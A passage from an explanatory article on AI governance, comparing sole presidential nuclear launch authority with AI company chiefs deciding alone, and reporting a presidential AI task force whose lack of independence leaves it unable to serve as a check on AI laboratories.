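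For Gibbons, the comparison with nuclear command is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power to order a nuclear launch alone, some members of Congress have tried to limit it, and several other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. She saw a similar danger in the heads of AI companies, who make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. Moving those decisions from a chief executive to a president would still leave them with one person, so the procedure for making them matters as much as who is in charge.

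So far Washington has moved towards presidential control rather than Rasser's agency. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). The task force has not taken over any laboratory. It may help the government learn what the companies are building, which officials seem to have badly needed to know in June. But the president can dismiss its leader or abolish it at will, so it cannot provide the independent check that Anthropic's critics and defenders both say they want.
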